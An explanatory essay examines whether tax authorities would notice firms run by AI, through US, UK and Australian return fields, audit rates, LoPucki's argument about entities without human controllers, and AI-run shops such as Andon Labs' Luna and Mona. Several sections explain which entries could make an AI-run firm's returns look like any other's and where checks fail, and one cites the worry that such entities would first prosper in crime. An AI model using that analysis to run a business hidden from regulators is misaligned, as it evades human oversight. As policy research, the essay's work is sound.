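# Corporate tax audits and whether tax authorities would notice firms run by AI

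## Would a tax authority notice a company run by AI, and what would noticing mean?

Nearly every lawful business has to report its income to a tax authority, such as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in the United States or HM Revenue and Customs in the United Kingdom. The authority then checks a fraction of those reports against the businesses' own records. AI systems have recently begun to hire staff, set prices and order stock for small shops. Some people expect that tax checks would reveal any business run by an AI system, because an official would eventually want to speak to whoever was in charge. An AI-run firm is a business in which an AI system makes the significant decisions, whether or not people own it, sign for it or hold office in it.

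A business files a tax return for each tax year. In the US, which federal return it files depends mainly on who pays the tax on its profit. A C corporation pays income tax itself and files Form 1120. An S corporation files Form 1120-S, but its shareholders pay the tax. Partnerships, which include most limited liability companies with more than one owner, file Form 1065, and the partners pay tax on their shares of the profit. The sole owner of an unincorporated business ordinarily reports its results on a personal return.

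In an audit, which the IRS calls an examination, a tax authority checks a filed return against the taxpayer's records. The IRS conducts a correspondence audit by letter, usually on one or two items. In a field audit, an examiner does much of the work in person, often at the business. In both, the examiner is checking whether the tax is right, and the question of who runs the business may or may not come up.

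### The argument that tax would expose an AI-run firm

The strongest argument that a tax authority would notice a company run by AI starts with the duty to file. A business that wants premises, staff and a bank account cannot lawfully stay out of the authority's records. From its tax return, the authority learns that it exists, roughly what it earns and who signs for it. A firm that doesn't file still appears in the information returns that employers, banks and payment processors send the IRS to report money they have paid to someone else. The authority therefore has figures that the firm did not supply, and a mismatch with the firm's own figures gives officials a reason to look closer.

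A tax authority looks closer by auditing the firm, which gives it powers that a journalist or a curious customer lacks. An examiner can demand the books and the contracts behind them, and can question the people who supposedly made the decisions. A manager who merely signs what an AI system has decided could probably produce an invoice, but would find it harder to explain why the firm dropped one supplier for another.

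An AI-run firm large enough to worry about would have large revenues, many trading partners and complicated returns, and tax authorities examine such firms more closely than they do small businesses. The firms that escaped notice would be small ones, such as a vending machine operator, that could do little harm.

The argument has no obvious author, and writers on AI and tax have mostly asked how to tax AI or how to steer it by taxing it. In Michigan Law's *Regulating autonomous AI through taxation*, the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah suggests giving an AI agent a very limited legal personality, enough to hold a bank account, and raising or lowering its tax rate according to how it behaves. The lecture in Marquette Today's *Can tax policy help us control artificial intelligence* (2025) also treats tax as a regulatory tool, though more for containing AI than for controlling it. A scheme like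 Avi-Yonah's works only if the tax authority already knows which taxpayers are AI agents, so it is not evidence that the authority would find out unaided.

*The taxman will eventually come for AI too* (2023), a column in Advisor Perspectives, expresses doubt that the IRS could discover and value services that AI systems might supply in kind, with no money changing hands. Bartering between neighbours already causes problems for the tax system, and the column predicts that AI will cause the same problems on a much larger scale. Its concern is the value of the work, and it doesn't address who directs that work. But it does show a limit of the argument about information returns, which applies only to payments that third parties see.

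### LoPucki's argument that governments cannot tell who is in control

In *Algorithmic Entities*, UCLA law professor Lynn LoPucki (2018) came to a much gloomier conclusion about what governments know. LoPucki gave four reasons why governments would struggle to police companies and similar legal bodies that no human controls. The law in most countries already makes such bodies possible. Companies can move quickly from one country's or state's rules to another's. Governments, above all American states, do not know who controls the companies they charter (bring into legal existence), so they cannot identify the ones without a human controller. And because jurisdictions compete to sell charters, a government that tightened its rules would mostly send the business elsewhere.

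The claim about control is the one that bears on noticing, and LoPucki supports it with evidence about how little is recorded. A US company register typically holds the name of whoever filed the papers, an address for legal documents and perhaps the name of a director or officer. None of these people need know who owns or controls the company. Where a register does list owners, they may be other companies. LoPucki also cites experiments by J.C. Sharman and colleagues, who approached 3,773 company-formation businesses in 181 countries and found that almost half did not ask for proper identification. Because so much information is missing about ordinary companies, LoPucki argues, its absence for an algorithmic one "will not arouse suspicions".

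Even the international standard assumes that a human controls every company. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, wants governments to be able to identify every company's beneficial owner, which it defines as the human who ultimately owns or controls the company. Officials who apply this definition will look for that person, and the definition has no category for a company without one.

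But part of the same article supports the other side. LoPucki thinks that requiring companies to disclose their beneficial owners is probably the best available way to detect those without a human controller. Such a company would have to say it had none or falsely name someone, and investigators could then test whether that person was plausibly in charge. Investigators of corruption cases report that front men usually confess once the police confront them. If the same is true in tax cases, questioning people is a strong method, but investigators may have no reason to start asking.

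This account describes US law as it stood in 2018. Congress has since passed an ownership-reporting law, the Corporate Transparency Act, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting. So the gap has not closed in the way LoPucki hoped.

This damages the tax argument less than it first seems, because it is mostly about registries. A state registry collects a little information when a company is formed and not much more afterwards. The IRS receives a return every year, gets information from third parties in between, and can send someone to ask questions. LoPucki does not examine whether those extra sources would reveal who makes a company's decisions, though the article notes a 2014 Obama administration proposal for the IRS to collect beneficial owners' details for every company organised in a US state. Congress did not adopt it.

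The two arguments also concern different kinds of firms. LoPucki expects companies without human controllers to prosper first in crime, where honest tax returns are unlikely, while the tax argument concerns lawful businesses. The article's definition also excludes a firm whose human owner lets an AI system make all the decisions, though such a firm counts as AI-run here.

In more recent legal writing, the law still needs a way to link AI systems to responsible people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls for a way to tie each action an AI takes to a human principal. It proposes a new legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. In the shorter version of the proposal, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), the government would issue each A-corp a secure digital key that identified its agents and linked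 its assets to it.

Delaware is considering a law that would let AI agents manage companies (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). A business would need only one human, according to Cawley (2026) in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) describes a letter of October 26 in which James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents. If a company registered openly as AI-managed, a tax examiner would have little left to discover, although Quinn describes transparency as a large open question in the plan. The tax argument therefore matters mainly for firms that use an ordinary legal form and don't disclose that AI runs them.

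### How much control the AI has

What a tax authority could notice depends on how much of the firm's work people still do. In many businesses AI only advises people, as when a manager reads the system's sales forecast and then chooses what to order. Such a business is not an AI-run firm. In others the system chooses the supplier, the price or the new employee, and a person signs the contract, often without changing anything. In the most extreme case, which is the one that worried LoPucki, no person takes part in making decisions or carrying them out for the firm.

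Real businesses do not always match one of these points exactly. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco company, announced in November 2026 that its AI "CEO", Steve, was autonomously running three businesses it had acquired. According to the same announcement, a human owner sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions. Depending on which decisions count as critical, the AI could be deciding or advising.

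The best-documented trials belong under "AI decides and people sign". In an early one, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of the company's Claude model ran an office shop and lost money. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco store since opened by Andon Labs, the AI safety start-up that worked with Anthropic on the office shop. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, provided $100,000 and told an AI agent named Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices, opening hours and staff. Andon Labs owns the business and formally employs every worker, so it is legally responsible for them. By August 2026 the store had made sales but no profit.

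That month the lab reported Luna's first dismissal, of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. People at the lab told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissing the worker, and the people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

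Other accounts of Andon Labs' businesses give a different impression. Good Morning America described the store as fully operated by AI, with the founders free to sit back and watch. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), co-founder Lukas Petersson speaks of real businesses with no human "decision-makers". Both descriptions fit most of what Luna does, but not the dismissal. If reporters who can interview the founders describe the same shop differently, an examiner working from a lease and a payroll would have even more trouble telling who runs it. Those two records lead to Andon Labs, a company with human founders and employees.

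### Five steps from filing to action

"Noticing" sounds like a single event. For a tax authority it takes five, in order:

1. The firm files a return, or the authority finds out that it has not. Information returns help here, at least for money that passes through employers, banks and payment processors.
2. The authority selects the return for audit. The IRS audits only a small share of business returns.
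3. An examiner makes contact. A letter querying one deduction counts, but it is a long way from an interview with the managers.
4. The examiner recognises that an AI system makes the decisions. The return itself is unlikely to settle this, since the forms deal mostly with money and ownership, so the examiner has to learn it from records or from people. Front men may well confess under questioning, but only to someone who has thought to question them about control.
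5. Someone can act on the discovery. Letting an AI system run a business is not in itself a tax offence, and tax secrecy restricts whom an official may tell.

An authority can recognise that AI runs a firm and still take no action, as Andon Labs' café in Stockholm suggests. An AI agent called Mona manages the café. According to *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026), Mona arranges the electricity and internet contracts, obtains permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and advertises for staff. Lichtenberg reports that the café passed an examination by Swedish labour inspectors. Andon Labs is open about Mona's role, so the inspectors presumably knew about it and found no breach of the rules they enforce. The café is also far below the scale at which the argument from size would start to apply. It has fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm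 café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

Because each step depends on the ones before it, the chance of getting through all five is the chance that the firm is in the records, times the chance that it is selected if it is in the records, and so on. The result can't be larger than the smallest of these chances. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every AI-run firm files, that the authority audits 1 in 100 of them each year, and that the examiner recognises AI control in 1 audit out of 10. Each firm then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being recognised in a given year, or about 1% over ten years if the years are independent.

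If there are 1,000 such firms, the chance that an examiner recognises at least one of them within a year is about 63%. On these numbers, a tax authority would probably learn quite soon that AI-run firms exist, but would go on missing nearly all of them. Audits could therefore give society some early warning of a trend, but they are unlikely to expose a particular firm that someone fears unless it is big enough for its chance of selection to be far above 1 in 100. For a company that the authority audits every year, selection hardly matters, and the outcome depends on whether the examiner recognises that an AI is making the decisions and whether anyone has the power to respond.

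## What do corporate and partnership tax returns record?

An audit starts from the return, so what an examiner can learn about a firm depends at first on what the firm reported there. US business returns contain great detail about money but much less about owners and workers, and none of the main ones includes a question about who, or what, makes the firm's decisions. The lines described below come from the forms for the 2025 tax year, which most businesses filed in 2026.

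### Money and workers on Form 1120

The first page of Form 1120, the IRS return for C corporations, is mostly a profit calculation. The corporation enters its gross receipts, subtracts customer refunds and the cost of goods sold, and adds interest, rent, royalties and other income. It then subtracts its expenses under fifteen headings, including wages, rent, advertising and depreciation. Subtracting any losses carried over from earlier years gives taxable income, which is taxed at a federal rate of 21%.

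This page shows an official how large the firm is, whether it makes money and roughly what it spends. It does not name customers or suppliers, and it has no line for AI. A firm that pays a developer to use an AI system would probably put the fees under the last heading, "other deductions". The IRS's *Instructions for Form 1120* (2026) require an attached statement listing these deductions by type and amount, so the fees might appear there as software or cloud services. A law firm that used AI only to summarise documents would make the same kind of entry.

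The returns record how much a company paid its workers but not how many it had. One line lists the pay of the company's officers, and another lists the salaries and wages of everyone else, apart from wages already counted in the cost of goods. The company also has to answer whether it made payments that require a Form 1099, the information return that covers many payments to contractors. An official would find the number of employees and their names in the company's payroll returns and wage statements. Even there, the absence of a human manager would be hard to spot. An AI-run firm may have a small wage bill for its sales, but so may a firm that relies on contractors or earns its income from a valuable patent.

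Each corporation also picks a business activity code for the activity that brings in the largest share of its receipts, and briefly describes its main product or service. The code depends on what the firm sells, so a bakery run by an AI system has the same code as any other bakery.

Schedule L is a balance sheet showing figures for the start and end of the year. It has lines for cash, unpaid customer bills, inventory, buildings, patents and other intangible assets, debts, and loans to and from shareholders. A corporation can leave it out if its receipts and its assets are both under $250,000, which would exempt many of the smallest AI-run firms.

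Large corporations have to report more than small ones. A corporation with assets of $10 million or more has to file Schedule M-3, which reconciles the profit in its own accounts with the profit on its return. If it also has audited financial statements, it may have to disclose tax positions that it is unsure would survive a challenge. The US parent of a multinational group with revenue of $850 million or more also reports where the group's profits arise, country by country. These requirements partly support the argument that a large AI-run firm would face closer attention than a vending machine operator. But a company could meet all of them without mentioning how it makes decisions.

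A corporation that files Form 1120 and uses accrual accounting can deduct a charitable gift for the year in which its board approved it, even if it pays the money a few months after the year ends. To claim the deduction, it must attach a declaration that the board adopted a resolution, with the date. This is a rare case of a return recording a decision by particular people, although a board that approved whatever an AI system recommended could truthfully make the same declaration.

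The other item is a box for personal service corporations, which are companies in fields such as consulting, engineering and law whose services are substantially performed by employees who own shares. The owner of a one-person consultancy might have to stop ticking the box if an AI system took over most of the work, or if the owner hired a team of junior consultants.

Some AI-run businesses would have no tax return of their own. A limited liability company with a single owner generally reports its income on the owner's return. A group of corporations can file one consolidated Form 1120 with the group's totals and supporting statements showing each member's income, deductions and balance sheet. An AI-run subsidiary in such a group would have its own statement but no separate return. An AI-run shop that was only a department of a larger company would have neither, because its sales and wages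 would be included in the company's totals.

### What a corporation reports about its owners

A corporation filing Form 1120 must list on an attachment, Schedule G, any person or organisation that held 20% or more of its voting stock directly, or 50% or more directly or indirectly, at the end of the tax year. A subsidiary also names its parent. If one foreign person held at least 25% of the voting power or value of its stock, the corporation gives the percentage and the owner's country. It also reports how many shareholders it has, if there are 100 or fewer, and whether its ownership changed by 80% or more during the year.

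Smaller shareholders stay anonymous. A corporation with six unrelated shareholders, each holding about 16.7%, would enter the number six and no names.

If a firm's human owner lets an AI system make all the decisions, the truthful answers on its return are still ordinary, because the owner holds the votes and the return names the owner. A company with no human in control at any level, the kind LoPucki worried about, could name another company as its shareholder. That would not look strange either, since every subsidiary does it. An official would have to trace the chain of shareholders company by company to find out whether it ended with a person.

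### Form 1125-E, the nearest thing to a question about who runs the firm

A corporation with total receipts of $500,000 or more that deducts pay for its officers must attach a one-page list of them. The IRS's *Form 1125-E* (2016), headed "Compensation of Officers", has room for twenty people. For each, the corporation enters:

- name and social security number (the last four digits are enough)
- the percentage of time devoted to the business
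- the percentage of the common and of the preferred stock that the officer owns
- the amount of pay.

The share of time is the most useful of these for finding an AI-run firm. A full-time founder would enter 100%, while someone who only signed documents should enter close to zero. If a profitable company's only officer reported spending 2% of their time on it, an official could reasonably wonder who did the rest of the work.

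But there would be many innocent explanations. A semi-retired owner may leave the business to a salaried manager who holds no office. One person may be the president of ten related companies and spend a tenth of the week on each. Time is also a poor measure of authority. The chair of a large company may make its most important decisions in a few days a year. An officer of an AI-run shop could work full-time serving customers and unpacking boxes without making any important decisions.

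The form has no column for job title or duties, and nowhere to state which decisions an officer makes or who else makes them. It records how much the officer worked and how much of the company the officer owns, because an examiner needs those facts to judge whether the officer's pay is reasonable. A C corporation can deduct pay but not dividends, so an owner who is also an officer has a reason to describe profit as salary. In an S corporation, such an owner has a reason to describe salary as profit, because payroll tax applies to the owner's salary but not to the owner's share of the profit.

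State law, or the law of the foreign country where a company is incorporated, determines who counts as an officer, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 1125-E* (2018). In practice, officers are usually people appointed to a post with a title, and they belong on the form's list of officers whether or not they do any work. An AI system that hired the staff and set the prices would not be listed unless that law allowed it to hold office, and it would have no social security number to enter.

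The instructions go beyond job titles in one place, the limit on deductions for executive pay. A publicly held corporation generally cannot deduct more than $1 million a year in pay for certain top employees, including anyone who acts as principal executive officer without holding the post. But the rule still applies to individuals, because its purpose is to cap the deduction for a person's pay. If an AI system did the chief executive's work without a salary, the corporation would have no pay for that work to deduct, so the cap would not apply to it.

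The form was also last revised in October 2016, according to the IRS's list of current forms in late 2025. That revision came years before an AI agent opened a shop in San Francisco. The IRS could add a column on who holds management authority, but the existing columns were enough to answer the question about pay.

### The signature and the "responsible party"

A corporate officer must sign and date Form 1120 at the bottom of the first page and give their title. The signer can be the president, a vice president, the treasurer, the chief accounting officer or another officer authorized to sign. The signer declares under penalties of perjury that they have examined the return and that it is "true, correct, and complete" to the best of their knowledge and belief.

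This helps the tax argument because it gives the IRS a named human who has accepted legal responsibility for the figures and whom an examiner can question. But the declaration covers only what is on the return. Someone who had read the return carefully and believed the figures could sign it truthfully even if an AI system had made every business decision that year. If they had not read it, their declaration that they had examined it would be false, but the IRS could not tell that from the signature.

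Returns often carry a second signature, because an accountant or other professional who is paid to prepare the return must sign it too. The IRS lets paid preparers sign by rubber stamp, mechanical device or computer program. The company can also tick a box allowing the IRS to discuss the return with the preparer. The IRS may then take routine questions about missing information or arithmetic to an outside accountant who knows the books well but may hardly know the managers.

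Before it files anything, a business normally applies for an employer identification number (EIN), the nine-digit number the IRS uses to identify it. The application includes a more direct question about who controls the business than the tax return does, because most applicants must name an individual as the "responsible party". The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the official watchdog over the IRS, defines responsible parties in *Further Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen the Controls* (2025) as those who control, manage or direct the entity and the disposition of its funds and assets.

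The responsible party a business names to the IRS is closer to showing who runs the firm than anything on the annual return. But one person can control a company by owning it while someone or something else manages it day to day, and if more than one party qualifies, the business chooses which to name. An owner who had handed the daily decisions to an AI system would still legally control the company and could correctly be named. The business must tell the IRS if its responsible party changes, but an owner who replaces a human manager with an AI system may see no change to report.

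The IRS also does little to check the answer. It issued more than 8.2 million EINs in fiscal year 2024, about 87% of them through its online system, which issues the number immediately. The IRS rated that system at the lowest of three levels of identity assurance, which does not require any link between the applicant and a real person. TIGTA found nine Social Security numbers that had been used to obtain 10,271 EINs between 2018 and 2023. It also found that errors in manual processing had let applicants list businesses and dead people as responsible parties. TIGTA's concern was fraud, and most businesses presumably name a real owner or officer. Still, given these findings, the responsible party is a starting point for an inquiry but poor proof of who is in charge. The IRS agreed with all twelve of TIGTA's recommendations, but it promised to raise the identity assurance level only if its own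 yearly review supported doing so.

### S corporations and partnerships

Form 1120-S, the return for an S corporation, resembles Form 1120 in its lines for receipts, expenses, assets and officers' pay, which is supported by Form 1125-E. An officer must also sign it. It gives much more information about owners. An S corporation can have no more than 100 shareholders, nearly all of whom must be individuals, and it reports each one's share of the profit on a Schedule K-1. The IRS also asks whether any shareholder was a trust, an estate, a nominee (someone who holds shares for another person) or a similar holder, and requires details if so. An official can therefore usually identify an S corporation's human owners directly from its return.

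The partnership return, Form 1065, has much the same income and expense lines, but no line for officers' pay and no equivalent of Form 1125-E. It instead has a line for guaranteed payments to partners, which are made for a partner's work or capital regardless of the partnership's profit. The return doesn't record how much time a partner spends on the business. A partnership can omit the balance sheet if its receipts are under $250,000, its assets are under $1 million, and it meets two conditions about its other filings.

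A partnership's return includes an IRS Schedule K-1 for everyone who was a partner at any time in the year, however small their stake, whereas a C corporation's return names only large shareholders. Each Schedule K-1 lists the partner's name, address, taxpayer number and entity type, and whether the partner is domestic or foreign. It also shows the partner's percentage of profit, loss and capital at the start and end of the year, and the partner's contributions and withdrawals.

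On the K-1, the partnership marks each partner as either a "general partner or LLC member-manager" or a "limited partner or other LLC member". Treasury regulations written for an earlier system of partnership audits defined a member-manager as a member with continuing exclusive authority, alone or with others, to make the management decisions. If no member had that role, every member counted as a member-manager. The box can therefore show who has the legal right to manage, but it would still be marked correctly if a member with that right let an AI system make the decisions. A hired manager who owns no part of the company receives no K-1 and so isn't recorded there, and the same would be true of an AI system.

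A partnership must also name a partnership representative unless it has validly opted out of the central audit system, according to the IRS guide to partnerships (2025). The representative deals with the IRS in an audit and can bind the partnership and all its partners. If the representative is a company, the partnership must name a human "designated individual" to act for it. The representative and the designated individual both need a US address and telephone number.

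Because of the partnership representative, an examiner always has somebody to call. But the representative does not have to be a partner, and may be an accountant whom the partnership chose for knowing tax law. The partner or member who signs the return may be a different person. A partnership can thus give the IRS two or three human names without naming the person or system that runs it.

The latest revisions did not add questions about management. Form 1065 and its K-1 were "mostly unchanged" for 2025, according to the IRS's *Treasury releases new partnership tax form instructions; agency welcomes feedback* (2026). The additions it lists are lines for the direct deposit of refunds and a checkbox for an exception to an international schedule. The IRS does ask on all three business returns whether the firm received or sold digital assets such as cryptocurrency, which shows that it can add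 a question about a new technology when tax depends on the answer.

### Two software companies with the same accounts

Suppose two C corporations each sell software and have receipts of $2 million. The founder of the first manages it full-time. An AI system manages the second, and its only officer reads and signs the documents that need a human signature, which takes about 40 hours a year. In both companies the officer owns all the stock. The invented figures below show the main entries on their returns, with two versions of the AI-run company. In one version its accounts match the founder's company on every line. In the other the company pays its officer for the work actually done and spends the difference on AI services. (The small change in payroll tax is left out.)

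| Entry | Run by founder | Run by AI, identical accounts | Run by AI, pay matches work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross receipts | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Officers' pay | $150,000 | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| Other salaries and wages | $700,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Rent | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Taxes and licences | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Advertising | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
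| Other deductions | $400,000 | $400,000 | $540,000 |
| Taxable income | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Tax at 21% | $105,000 | $105,000 | $105,000 |
| Business activity | Software publishing | Software publishing | Software publishing |
| Large shareholder | One individual | One individual | One individual |
| Officer's time (Form 1125-E) | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Officer's common stock (Form 1125-E) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
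| Signed by | President | President | President |

With identical accounts, the officer's share of time is the only entry in the table that differs. The signing officer's share would look odd beside the pay because, if a full working year is 2,000 hours, the founder earns $75 an hour and the signing officer $3,750. An examiner who noticed would have good reason to ask questions, most obviously whether the $150,000 is really a dividend that the company should not have deducted. The examiner could settle that by disallowing part of the deduction, and might never ask who chose the company's products and prices.

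When the officer's pay matches the work, it comes to $250 an hour, an ordinary rate for a professional. Officers' pay is lower and other deductions are higher. The attached statement might show an extra $140,000 for software or computing, but a human-managed software company that used AI heavily to write code could have the same bill. All of these entries would be true, and an official could read them without learning that an AI system was in charge.

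If the two firms had been limited liability companies with two owners each, their returns would lack the clearest clue, because partnerships do not report how much time anyone spends on the business. The guaranteed payments might still differ, but both firms could truthfully list their owners as member-managers.

### How far officials can trace owners through partnerships

Owners at least appear on the returns, so tracing them ought to be easier than working out who makes decisions. Tracing owners can still be hard in a partnership, because a partner may be another partnership with partners of its own. To reach a person, an official has to follow the K-1s from one partnership to the next and multiply the shares along the way.

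The IRS gives a simple example of indirect ownership in its instructions for Form 1120. Corporation A owns 50% of Partnership B, which owns 70% of Partnership C, so A indirectly owns 50% × 70% = 35% of C. A also owns 15% of C directly, which brings its total to 50%, just enough that it must report the stake. Real structures can have many more layers, and ownership may loop back so that a partnership indirectly owns part of itself.

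Michael Cooper and colleagues tried to do this tracing for the whole country in *Business in the United States* (2016). Using federal tax records for 2011, they linked the K-1s that partnerships had filed to the records of the partners named on them. They could not classify the partners who received about 20% of partnership income, and 15% of the income arose in partnerships that owned one another in circles. The researchers had access to the IRS's own data, so the gaps came from the limits of the records at the time, and an official looking at a single return would have seen less.

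A later study, *Where in the World Does Partnership Income Go?* (Love, 2026), also used federal tax records but got much further, describing the ultimate destination of 99% of reported partnership income. Partnerships now report more than a third of US business profits. The study found that over $1 trillion of partnership income went to foreign owners between 2011 and 2019, more than economists had thought, and that most of that went to tax havens. The patterns were consistent with investment firms shielding their investors from tax or from reporting. Reporting seems to have improved after the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, a US law that makes foreign financial institutions report on American customers.

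The 80% and 99% results are closer than they look, because income can be traced to a company in a tax haven without identifying the person behind that company. Based on the newer work, the IRS could probably find the people behind most domestically owned partnerships if it tried. If an AI-run firm were held through a haven company, US returns might show its ownership only as far as the haven.

US partnerships control more than $40 trillion in assets, according to *The Spiderweb of Partnership Tax Structures* (Hess, Black and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included an IRS researcher, found that audits of partnerships with complex structures were 4% less likely than other audits to end in extra tax, but the assessments were larger. On average, these audits produced $20 of assessments for each dollar the IRS spent, over eight times the rate for corporations. The team took this as a sign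 that more enforcement could raise a lot of revenue.

Those returns suggest that auditors can work out complicated ownership when they have the time, which supports the tax argument. However, the auditors were looking for unpaid tax. If they found all of it, they would know who the owners were and how much tax was due, but not how the business made its decisions.

### Company returns in the UK and Australia

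The ordinary company returns in Britain and Australia have the same emphasis on money. (Some multinational groups must also prepare transfer pricing files or economic substance returns, which go further into who does what.)

A British company files form CT600 with HM Revenue and Customs. The form covers turnover, profits, reliefs and the tax due, and the company sends its accounts and a tax computation with it. The accounts include some information that the American return lacks, such as the average number of employees and, in larger companies, the directors' total pay. The British return has no equivalent of Form 1125-E and no entry for how much time a director spends on the business.

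The CT600 ends with a declaration that the return is correct and complete. The person making it gives their name and status, such as director or company secretary. An authorised agent can make the declaration in place of an officer. British company law also requires every company to have at least one human director, and the public register lists the company's directors and, usually, the people who own or control more than a quarter of it. An HMRC official can therefore find someone to question far more easily than an American official could from a state register, although the director may have left the decisions to an AI system.

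An Australian company reports its main business activity, any holding company, its total wage bill and its payments to people associated with it. Australia goes further than the US or Britain by requiring a company that does business there to appoint a particular person, called a public officer, for tax purposes. The officer must be an adult who ordinarily lives in Australia and is capable of understanding the appointment. An AI system could not meet those conditions, but a bookkeeper with no say in how the company was run could. The public officer makes the declaration on the company's return, answers to the tax office for the company's duties under the income tax law, and can face penalties if the company doesn't meet them.

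## How often does the IRS audit companies and partnerships?

The IRS has audited, or is still auditing, about 1 in 250 C corporation returns for the 2021 tax year, 1 in 790 S corporation returns and 1 in 850 partnership returns. For the very largest corporations, the rate is more than 1 in 3. An AI-run firm's chance of being audited therefore depends heavily on its size and the type of return it files.

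### How the IRS counts its audits

These figures come from the 2025 Data Book, which the IRS published in June 2026. The audit rate for a tax year is the number of returns that examiners have audited or are auditing, divided by the number filed. The IRS counted audits as of September 30, 2025, the last day of its fiscal year.

The IRS used to calculate audit rates by dividing the audits it closed in a fiscal year by the returns it received in the previous calendar year. According to the IRS's *Examination coverage and recommended additional tax after examination*, it dropped this method in its 2019 volume because audits no longer closed on as regular a schedule. Rates in older articles may therefore differ from those below.

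The Data Book also gives rates for 2022 and 2023, but these are incomplete because the IRS is still opening audits for both years. The IRS normally has three years from a return's due date to assess more tax, and 2021 is the latest tax year for which that period has ended. It has six years if the return understated income by 25% or more, and no time limit in cases of fraud.

The audit rate for a given year can rise a lot before it is final. In the IRS's *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2024*, the 2022 audit rate for corporations with at least $20 billion in assets was 18.2%. A year later, that same rate had risen to 29.1%.

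Even the older rates can still change. Between the same two volumes, the 2015 rate for these very large corporations rose from 69.6% to 71.6%. Comparing 2015 with 2021 therefore slightly exaggerates how far audits of the largest companies have fallen, because the 2021 rate has had less time to rise. But the rate also fell between tax years measured at the same age, from 42.6% for 2020 (as of September 2024) to 35.9% for 2021 (as of September 2025).

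### Audit rates by type and size of business

| Return | Number filed for 2021 | Audit rate, 2015 | Audit rate, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All C corporations | 1,557,525 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| – assets under $250,000 | 632,014 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| – $1 million to $5 million | 176,971 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| – $10 million to $50 million | 42,316 | 6.1% | 1.1% |
| – $100 million to $250 million | 7,394 | 15.0% | 3.5% |
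| – $250 million to $500 million | 3,729 | 17.8% | 1.1% |
| – $1 billion to $5 billion | 2,973 | 29.8% | 5.7% |
| – $5 billion to $20 billion | 932 | 43.9% | 18.5% |
| – $20 billion or more | 512 | 71.6% | 35.9% |
| S corporations | 5,120,552 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Partnerships | 4,467,584 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Audit rates fell in every row. They halved for the largest corporations and fell by more than 80% for those with $10 million to $50 million in assets.

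These figures support the argument that a large AI-run firm would face closer attention, at least if it were among the roughly 1,400 corporations with $5 billion or more in assets. The support is much weaker below that level, where the audit rate doesn't rise steadily with size. For 2021, a corporation with $300 million in assets had about a 1 in 90 chance of an audit, the same as one with $20 million.

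Assets are also an imperfect measure of a firm's importance. A software company can have large sales but few assets, which would place it in the table among the small companies that the IRS seldom audits. The two software companies in the earlier example, with receipts of $2 million, would probably have assets under $1 million. The 2021 audit rate for companies that small was 0.5% or less.

Audit rates for some middle-sized corporations have risen slightly. The 2022 rate, still incomplete, is already 1.5% for those with $10 million to $50 million in assets and 4.4% for those with $100 million to $250 million. The IRS had closed 889 of the audits of companies with between $10 million and $250 million in assets, and 729 of those led to no change in the tax.

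### Large partnerships

The Data Book does not divide partnerships by size, but TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) gives IRS figures for those with at least $10 million in assets. Their audit rate fell from 2.7% for 2011 to under 0.1% for 2023, while the number of returns they filed rose from 140,577 to 334,686.

Audits for 2023 are unfinished, so the comparison somewhat overstates the fall. But the IRS put the rate for these partnerships at 0.1% for 2019, which is well outside the normal time limit for audits. For the same year, the rate was 0.08% for partnerships of every size and 1.7% for C corporations with $10 million to $50 million in assets. So the argument from size, which works for the biggest corporations, almost completely fails for partnerships of this size.

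In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the audit rate for large partnerships had fallen since 2007 to under 0.5%. The IRS set up a special program for the largest partnerships in 2021, but in December 2025 the program covered only 82 of them.

### In person or by post

When the IRS audits a company or partnership, it usually plans a field audit rather than one conducted by mail. In fiscal 2025, it closed 7,495 audits of C corporations and classed 7,455 of them, more than 99%, as field audits. The share was 96% for S corporations and 88% for partnerships.

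Examiners generally carry out field audits in person, but the IRS notes in a footnote that some "may ultimately be conducted through correspondence". The Data Book has no separate count of these, so 7,455 is an upper limit on the number of corporate audits that involved a visit or a face-to-face meeting.

The IRS audited about 0.3% of all personal returns for 2021, and some of these returns come from sole owners reporting a business. Only 11% of the audits of personal returns it closed in fiscal 2025 were field audits, though the share may well be higher for people with business income.

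The IRS can also audit a firm's employment tax returns if it has staff. It closed 31,268 audits of these returns in fiscal 2025, about twice as many as for C corporations, S corporations and partnerships combined, and classed about three quarters of them as field audits. Most employers file these returns every quarter, and the IRS audited only about 0.1% of those for 2021. Still, an AI-run firm with human employees has a somewhat higher chance of contact with an examiner than it would from income tax audits alone.

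### Audits that change nothing

Many audits end with no change to the return. The share of closed audits that end this way is called the no-change rate, and two official figures for partnerships in tax year 2021 differ widely. TIGTA gave a rate of 47%. According to the 2025 Data Book, the IRS had closed 3,845 audits of 2021 partnership returns, 3,405 of them (89%) with no change.

TIGTA got its lower figure by using the previous year's Data Book and by dividing the no-change audits by all audits, including those still open. In the IRS volume for 2024 there are 2,456 no-change audits, 2,677 closed audits and 2,513 open ones:

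2,456 ÷ (2,677 + 2,513) = 47%

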